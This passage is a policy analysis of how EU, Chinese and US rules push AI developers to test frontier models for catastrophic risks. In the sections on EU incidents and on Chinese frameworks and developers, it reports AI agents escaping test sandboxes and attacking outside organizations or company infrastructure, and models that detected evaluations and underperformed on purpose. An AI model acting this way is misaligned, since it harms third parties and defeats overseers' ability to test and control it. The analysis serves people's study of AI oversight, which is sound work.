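Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, rejected the offer the same month, writing that the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported AI safety, but it called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions overreach.

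Some signatories had similar complaints. Google said publicly that it worried the Act and the code would slow AI development in Europe, citing copyright, approval delays and the exposure of trade secrets. Mistral had joined other European companies that summer in asking the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. Anthropic was more enthusiastic, saying the code reflected principles of transparency and safety that the company had long supported.

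None of the objections was mainly about testing for catastrophic risks, so a signature on the code is a poor measure of how willing a company is to test. xAI, the clearest example, did not sign two chapters but accepted the one on dangerous capabilities, so a comparison of signers and refusers should count it as a signer.

Article 55 still applies to Meta, so the company has to show the Commission by means other than the code that it adequately evaluated any systemic-risk model it sells in Europe. xAI has to do the same for its transparency and copyright obligations. Signers have promised outside evaluators, strong elicitation and a detailed report, but a company that refused to sign can argue that something else satisfies the Act's looser wording. The AI Office then has to decide whether it agrees.

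### From dialogue to formal requests

New models have had to comply with these rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models that were already on sale when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. In the year before enforcement began, a developer that released a new model and ignored Article 55 was breaking the law but faced no immediate risk of a fine.

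The AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues", discussing risk assessments with providers and pressing them to improve. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" that the Office will go on using, with its formal powers in reserve. The talks make the law's effect harder to measure. If the Office persuaded a developer to run better tests, the improvement came before the penalties did and may have left no public trace, so a study that looked only for a jump in August 2026 would miss it.

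Since that month, the Commission has been able to demand information, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission can also test a model itself. The regulation of August 2026 lets it ask for the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logs that would reveal what its evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare for their tests. In urgent cases, the Commission can provisionally keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A provider that receives preliminary findings against it has at least 21 days to respond.

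The Commission may appoint independent experts to run these evaluations. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they had a contract with the provider concerned or any other provider during at least the previous twelve months. This rule may leave few candidates, because many people who know how to run such tests have recently worked for a developer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which broke the news two days later, dated them only to that week. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

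Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. It also asked how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies it had questioned, and said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. A company that does not answer can expect another request, and a fine if it ignores that one too.

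The questions about outside evaluators matter because they concern the quality of testing. A developer that complies only on paper can easily produce a safety framework, but it would have more trouble explaining why no outsider had examined its model.

Whether the AI Office can use the answers depends on its staff. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 people there worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. If the rules apply to between 5 and 15 providers, that is roughly two to seven people for each provider, which may release several models a year. The chairs of the safety chapter had supported a proposal for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They recommended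 that the Commission copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but has recruited experts from the leading developers by offering higher pay and hiring faster.

The AI Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts. Several civil society groups still thought the office was relying too heavily on what companies told it. They argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations (summarized in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and computing power figures, and to use all its powers to follow up its requests.

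### The break-in at Hugging Face

Incidents at two AI developers soon tested the new powers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic also reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

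Senior Commission officials responded on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Euractiv, however, reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. The code, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. Because such reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies met the deadline.

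On 9 October, the European Commission held a special meeting of its expert panel about models that had escaped control. Three days later, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. By late November, the office had asked for more information. Uuk lists its questions, which covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and each company's changes to its risk assessment and security.

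As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Any case would first have to settle whether the Act applies to such accidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers think this exclusion puts the incidents beyond the AI Office's reach, since both happened during tests. Stanciuc writes that Bloomberg's sources, however, thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

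Both sides can find support in the legal texts. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the mention of development would mean little if the duty covered nothing before the sale. The code covers a model's entire life, including development before release, and recommends sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that keep a model from escaping. But the exclusion explicitly mentions testing, and a voluntary code cannot extend the law it helps companies follow.

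The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, though OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they never meant their agents to reach the real world. It protects only work on models not yet on the market, so the case against the companies would be stronger if the models involved were already on sale. The companies could also point out that the attacks took place before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The Commission might answer that a poor risk assessment is a failure that continues until the company corrects it.

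If the Act does not cover internal tests, European law gives a company little reason to contain its agents securely until it is ready to sell the model. If the Act does cover them, running an ambitious cyber evaluation creates a legal risk, which adds to the cost of testing that was compared earlier with the expected fine. Some developers would probably respond by building better sandboxes. Others might choose easier tests, which are safer but reveal less about what a model can do.

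## What Chinese filing rules and standards require

In China, a company must get the authorities to accept its security assessment before it can open a chatbot to the public, whereas European law lets a developer assess its own model and start selling it without waiting for approval. If the Chinese authorities refuse, the company cannot offer the chatbot at home, which for most companies would be worse than a fine. Chinese developers therefore test a great deal before launch. But the tests mostly check whether a service produces forbidden content and runs securely, and do little to measure whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

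### From application to launch

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* calls them China's first specific administrative regulation on such services. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only internally, or sells it only abroad, does not have to file. Article 17 further limits the duty to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Regulators interpret this broadly, and include general-purpose chatbots.

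The provider first assesses its own service or hires a firm to do it. The provider then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. It also submits its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and can try out the service. They forward the application to the CAC's central office, which makes the final decision. A product that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration.

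According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a provider passes the filing review only if it shows that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is transparent and reliable enough. A provider that fails can correct the faults and apply again, but it cannot launch until it passes. If it launches anyway, the authorities can use the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

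This is a strong deterrent, because officials can easily notice a public chatbot that has no filing, and the provider could lose its whole domestic market. But it gives a company no reason to run tests that the filing does not require.

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), then a professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued that Chinese AI law offered the public little protection and mainly signaled support for the industry's growth. Zhang warned that regulators could fall behind the technology until accidents or even disasters followed. This criticism can be right even if the filing process is demanding, because officials can be strict about political content and lenient about everything else.

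### What a developer measures

The Interim Measures set goals but do not specify how to test for them. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), China's main standards body for AI safety, provided the details in GB/T 45654-2025, a standard that took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so a company can in principle ignore it, but officials judge filings by its criteria. A provider that used other criteria would have to persuade officials to accept them before it could launch. Meta, by contrast, could refuse the EU's Code of Practice and keep selling its models.

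The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates core socialist values, such as calls to overthrow the government, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial wrongs (such as revealing trade secrets), violations of individual rights (such as privacy), and unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters (such as medical advice).

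In a technical document issued in February 2024 and later developed into the standard, TC260 told providers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each kind of forbidden content or discrimination and at least 20 for each of the others. Testers then had to draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable.

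Providers also needed 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples from each set, the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The second set included questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider could not pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

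The filing assesses how a finished service behaves with its filters and trained refusals in place, whereas in a good dangerous capability evaluation, evaluators try to get past them. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous could pass the filing by refusing to discuss it. If the company also published the weights, users could train away the refusals, and the filing would provide no evidence about how the modified model behaves.

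The pass mark is also unsuited to catastrophic risks. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still meet the 90 percent threshold. That failure rate may be tolerable for biased remarks or factual errors, but even one complete answer on how to make a biological weapon could be too many.

The 2024 document asked providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass mark for these risks, so a provider could meet every numerical requirement without testing for any of them.

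Chinese regulators have used the same approach for newer products. The regulation on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, requires a security assessment in eight areas, according to a University of Cologne blog. Providers must do one when they first launch a service, after major technical changes, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The EU instead bases its triggers on training computation.

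Zhang and colleagues see the filing system as a foundation for testing more severe risks, because regulators have shown they are willing to set numerical thresholds. An August 2026 Compliance Week article makes a similar point in its title, *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. The CAC could add a biological test to the existing filing and withhold approval from any service that failed.

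### Whether any test for catastrophic risks is compulsory

The Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its review in June 2026 and found no binding national rule in China that required tests for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks. In a paper published the same month, Zhang and colleagues recommended that Chinese regulators introduce such a requirement.

Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave a similar account in an interview. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, Zhang said that regulation of the most advanced models does not require regular red-teaming (adversarial testing) and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

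No measure published since June has changed this, although official documents discuss catastrophic risks more and more openly. The most important of these documents is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from 2024, as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks of AI, and adds preventing loss of control as a principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also found growing concern about the misuse of open-source models, which matters in China because most of its leading developers publish their weights.

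TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance and with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version pays more attention to how models behave during tests. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists risks that include models deceiving their evaluators or hiding what they can do. It cites reports of models that recognized a test and deliberately did worse, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real computer systems to improve their scores. It also warns of agents that, without being told to, plan and carry out cyberattacks to complete a legitimate task.

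The TC260 framework covers some of the dangers that frontier risk testing looks for, but it is still guidance. For catastrophic risks, TC260 calls only for active research into principles that everyone could agree on, so it does not yet have a test to impose.

Officials issued several warnings around the same time. On 10 September, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. Three days later, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Chen's essay listed six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings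 but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). Such warnings can precede a law, and Chinese companies probably take them seriously, but the warnings do not require developers to test anything.

In May, the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve how they detect, stop and recover from improper behavior by an agent. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, and they focus more on controlling a running product than on testing it before release. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments but do not require them.

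An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks but, according to AI Safety in China, created no new legal requirements. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies, issued in September 2025, mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly. Legal scholars have proposed stronger measures. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, for example, wants the central government to have explicit power to suspend the development of extremely risky systems. China has discussed a comprehensive AI law since 2023 but has not set a date for one.

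Shanghai also has a draft local standard. Local standards in China are recommendations even after adoption, so the draft could not create a national duty in its present form. It could still gain influence the way GB/T 45654 did, if officials began to judge companies by it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Tests it requires for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks |
|---|---|---|
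| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | None by name; a general security assessment before launch |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but officials judge filings by it | None; tests cover content, rights and reliability |
| Cybersecurity Law, AI clause (2025) | Binding | None |
| AI companion regulation (2026) | Binding | None by name; a security assessment of the service |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidance | None by name; better control of agents in use |
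| Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | Recommended | None; both describe the risks |
| Shanghai standard | Draft | None while it remains a draft |
| Export registration (October 2026) | Binding | None reported |
| Export catalog revision (October 2026) | Draft | None reported |

The table covers only published rules. Filing brings developers into regular contact with officials, who could privately ask for a cyber or biological test. If they do, Chinese developers face more legal pressure than the published rules alone create.

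### Export controls on cyber abilities

The draft measures of October 2026 deal with dangerous abilities more directly, though their purpose is to control exports. On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export catalog, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

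The controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing such technology on servers abroad, but not when foreign customers use it through a programming interface, website or mobile app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

A separate rule on registering exports took effect the same day (EconoTimes, *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft*, 2026). Less than a week later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of China's leading developers, had completed registration for publishing models openly and licensing them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026).

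If the catalog becomes law, it could give companies a reason to run cyber evaluations, because they would need to know whether a model can generate malicious code before exporting its weights. It could also discourage them from publishing a high score, which might show that the model belonged in a restricted class. The same rule could therefore increase testing and reduce disclosure, and a count of published results would show only the reduced disclosure.

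### Tests run by state-affiliated institutes

Some of the most informative tests of Chinese models come from outside the companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tested 15 open-source models that write code. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT announced ratings in July 2025 and published the full results in November. It rated one model "controllable risk" (its lowest category), three low risk, nine medium and two high.

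The institute tested for ordinary faults, such as broken code, as well as for misuse. According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise who described in words the attack they wanted obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used more advanced tricks to get around their safeguards. They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

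This is closer to frontier risk testing than anything in the filing standard, because it measures how much a model helps an untrained attacker. But CAICT did not publish the individual models' ratings, so customers and rivals cannot tell whether the two high-risk models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, and the companies face little public pressure to fix them. The results also do not show what the companies had tested themselves, because all 15 models were open source and CAICT could have run its tests without the developers' help.

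In its report, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, judging the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. CAICT said that foreign evaluations tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

In February 2026, CAICT broadened its program with AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which includes deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of this list, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would assess the rest. Companies sign up for the assessments and receive certificates, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose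 not to take part.

Other state-led work has kept to more familiar problems. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that in July 2026 authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed nonprofit, has published much more on catastrophic risks. In July 2025, it released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise. The framework defines "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as unacceptable levels of risk. If a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protections and oversight before going ahead. Crossing a red line can mean restricting the model's further development or release. One red line for biology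 is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework names two benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, for measuring a model's biological knowledge and laboratory skills.

The laboratory and Concordia AI then applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models and published the results. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls this a significant step forward for China, where evaluators had previously paid little attention to deception by models or to biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory and Concordia AI used Inspect, a software package from the UK's AI Security Institute, for the evaluations.

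Shanghai AI Laboratory also helped write PACEbench, a cyber benchmark meant to be more realistic than isolated exercises like those in Cybench. The model has to find the vulnerable computers in a network and may have to combine several weaknesses to get through working defenses. In 2025, seven leading models managed some simple tasks but did much worse on the complex networks, and none got past defenses such as a web application firewall. More recent models are much better at cyberattacks.

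No law required this work, and it resembles what evaluators in Britain and America do. It fits the view that skills and norms spread through the safety community better than the view that developers test because of legal exposure. The laboratory's work may soon influence Chinese standards too. When TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, it chose the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, as chair, and he called at the first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The group's published priorities for the year were more conventional, including agent safety, guardrails and data protection.

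### What DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax have tested

Less is known about the companies' own testing. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how hard its testers tried, which models they examined or whether the results affected a release. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek went beyond the filing standard, whose 31 risks include neither subject.

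Z.ai was more open when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and worked with vetted security partners during the delay. The weights have since become public.

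Z.ai reported the CyberGym score of its earlier GLM-5 only as a measure of skill. With GLM-5.3, it used the scores to judge harm and changed the release as a result, which makes the tests a dangerous capability evaluation. Z.ai did this two months before the government proposed export controls on cyber abilities, so no published rule can have required it. Z.ai may still have expected such a rule or wanted to avoid one.

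Two weeks is short for such tests, about half the time the EU's code considers appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organizations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks. The delay could give defenders time to fix their software, but once the weights are public, its benefit to safety depends on whether the new safeguards still work after users modify the model.

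MiniMax kept tighter control over M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that, according to MiniMax, M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes that had no previously reported breaks, and had combined vulnerabilities to escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal defenses, restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and offered those abilities separately to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. Some of the findings emerged during training, so they are partly a by-product of development rather than the result of a planned safety test.

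Around the beginning of December 2026, DeepSeek published a systemic risk management policy. It describes how the company will assess potential threats from its models and sets stricter requirements for releasing the most advanced ones. The policy appears to be the kind of safety framework that none of the Chinese developers in the institute's review had in June. The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", so DeepSeek may have had its legal exposure in Europe in mind, though Chinese officials and scholars use similar language. How DeepSeek applies the policy will become clear only with its next major releases.

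Outsiders have also added to the public record. In August 2026, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox that the UK's AI Security Institute was using to test it. The same month, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold. Because Chinese developers usually publish their weights, foreign and independent evaluators can run such tests without asking permission, which partly makes up for what the companies don't disclose.

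### Industry commitments

Chinese companies had already promised to do more than the filing requires. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments organized by the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body closely linked to CAICT. They pledged to test models before and after release, including by red-teaming and by checking whether the models behave as intended. The commitments did not specify which abilities to test or what result should stop a release.

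An updated version from July 2025 included a request that signers strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies signed that had not signed the first version. DeepSeek was missing, according to Elmgren and colleagues. A reader commented under their article that this was misleading. According to the reader, the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises. This is hard to reconcile with the five new signatures that Zhang and colleagues count, but it is still a reason to be cautious about treating DeepSeek's absence as a refusal. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on the safety of AI agents.

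Chinese developers have a poor record of keeping international safety commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and some other Chinese developers joined later. Signers agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no Chinese signer had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. As of June 2026, Z.ai still had not published a framework.

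None of these commitments has an enforcement mechanism comparable to the filing requirement, under which a company that falls short cannot launch. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that presented the 2025 version, had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own at the time, so it could hardly act as the informed outsider that King and Lenox thought self-regulation needed.

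### Two readings of the missing disclosures

Chinese developers publish very little about safety tests of any kind. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published at or before launch. SemiAnalysis noted that companies could have run tests privately.

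The figure overstates the problem because the 857 releases must include many small models and minor variants, as well as models from years when almost nobody tested for catastrophic risks. It also understates the problem, since a published "safety" result may concern offensive content rather than weapons or cyberattacks. The count still shows that companies normally publish no safety results, even when their services had to pass an assessment before launch.

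One explanation is that companies run only the tests the state asks for. The Future of Life Institute leans toward this view. It wrote that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than leadership by the companies, and it called complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". CAICT's remark that Chinese evaluations concentrate on domestic law also fits this explanation. If it is right, a binding rule on biological or cyber tests would change company practice quickly, because developers already have staff and procedures for meeting the filing requirements.

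The other explanation is that companies test more than outsiders can see but report the results to the state, not the public. Companies submit test questions and assessment results to the CAC as part of a filing, and the CAC does not publish them. CAICT withholds the names of the models it rates as risky. Zhang Linghan's description of a system built on timely reports to the government fits this explanation, as do DeepSeek's unpublished evaluations. If so, requiring companies to test might change little about what they do, while requiring them to publish could reveal testing they had already done.

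Both explanations are probably right about different risks. For forbidden content, companies do the testing the filing requires and give the results to the regulator. For cyberattacks, the idea that companies stop at the legal minimum no longer fits well, since Z.ai and MiniMax reported dangerous abilities and restricted or delayed their releases though no published rule required it. Both did so once their models were capable enough to be obviously dangerous, which suggests that capability mattered at least as much as law.

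Biological testing is the hardest to assess. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published biological evaluations, but the tests that DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax are known to have run concern cyberattacks and self-replication. These three companies may have given the government biological results in confidence or may never have run such tests, and the public record doesn't show which.

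## What United States federal and state law requires

No US federal statute requires developers to test AI models for catastrophic risks, so on paper American developers are about as free in this respect as Chinese ones. But in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to make Anthropic shut off its two newest models, and in November California sued OpenAI under consumer-protection and nuisance law. California also has a statute written specifically for frontier models, and a similar New York statute takes effect in January 2027.

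### Voluntary testing at the federal level

The nearest thing to a federal duty to test was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defense. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans and the results of red-team tests to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Until the government issued guidance on testing, developers had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, so the order did not at first require them to test.

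President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy, now marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Congress has not replaced it. A bipartisan House task force had made 89 recommendations, some on advancing AI evaluations, according to a hearing document from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). By September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson was describing the proposals as "rendered obsolete" by technical progress, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

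The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still tests models when developers agree to it. CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It can examine a model before release and tell the developer what it found, but it cannot require access, impose a fine or stop a launch.

Developers that stay out of voluntary testing can still face public pressure to join. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House publicly pressed Meta to submit its latest models for federal review, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. Meta had released Muse Spark in April without a testing agreement, so at least at that time, a developer could launch a leading model without one.

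Trump added another voluntary program on 2 June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The program covers only cyber abilities, which the National Security Agency (NSA) measures with classified benchmarks. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers are then expected to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

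The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the program, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. On 3 August, a White House official said the tests were final but did not explain how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

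A public list of cyber tests could help attackers or let developers train for the tests, but keeping it secret prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the tests are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers' fees, check the assessments.

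As with CAICT's tests in China, a dangerous ability that the NSA finds is not evidence that the developer looked for one.

### How export controls took Fable 5 off the market

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release without any statute on AI. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs an export license for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

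According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig recounts that the company called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government did not publish the order. The government ended the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert.

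The legal basis was open to challenge. American export rules can treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. But a chatbot's user receives its answers, not the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the letter targeted the models rather than any controlled information in their answers. The essay adds that if Commerce was worried about answers the models might give in future, its own export bureau has taken the position that potential access alone is not a release.

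The directive gave every developer with a strong cyber model a reason to test more, although it did not order Anthropic to run a test. To avoid the same treatment, a developer can try harder to break its own safeguards before launch or give government testers early access to the model. It may also publish less about what the model can do, and China's draft export controls create the same risk. Because officials had published no standard for safeguards, developers could not work out how much testing would be enough.

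The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that such federal steps together amount to "a de facto licensing regime". It contrasts the suspension with the June order, which states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The licensing claim probably goes too far for the industry as a whole, because the directive named one company and lasted less than three weeks. It is more convincing as a claim about incentives, since a developer that has seen a rival lose its best products overnight may treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

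### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Later White House statements list xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in its place. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though both signed the EU's Code of Practice. The six companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), outside evaluation, and a review by an independent committee of the board.

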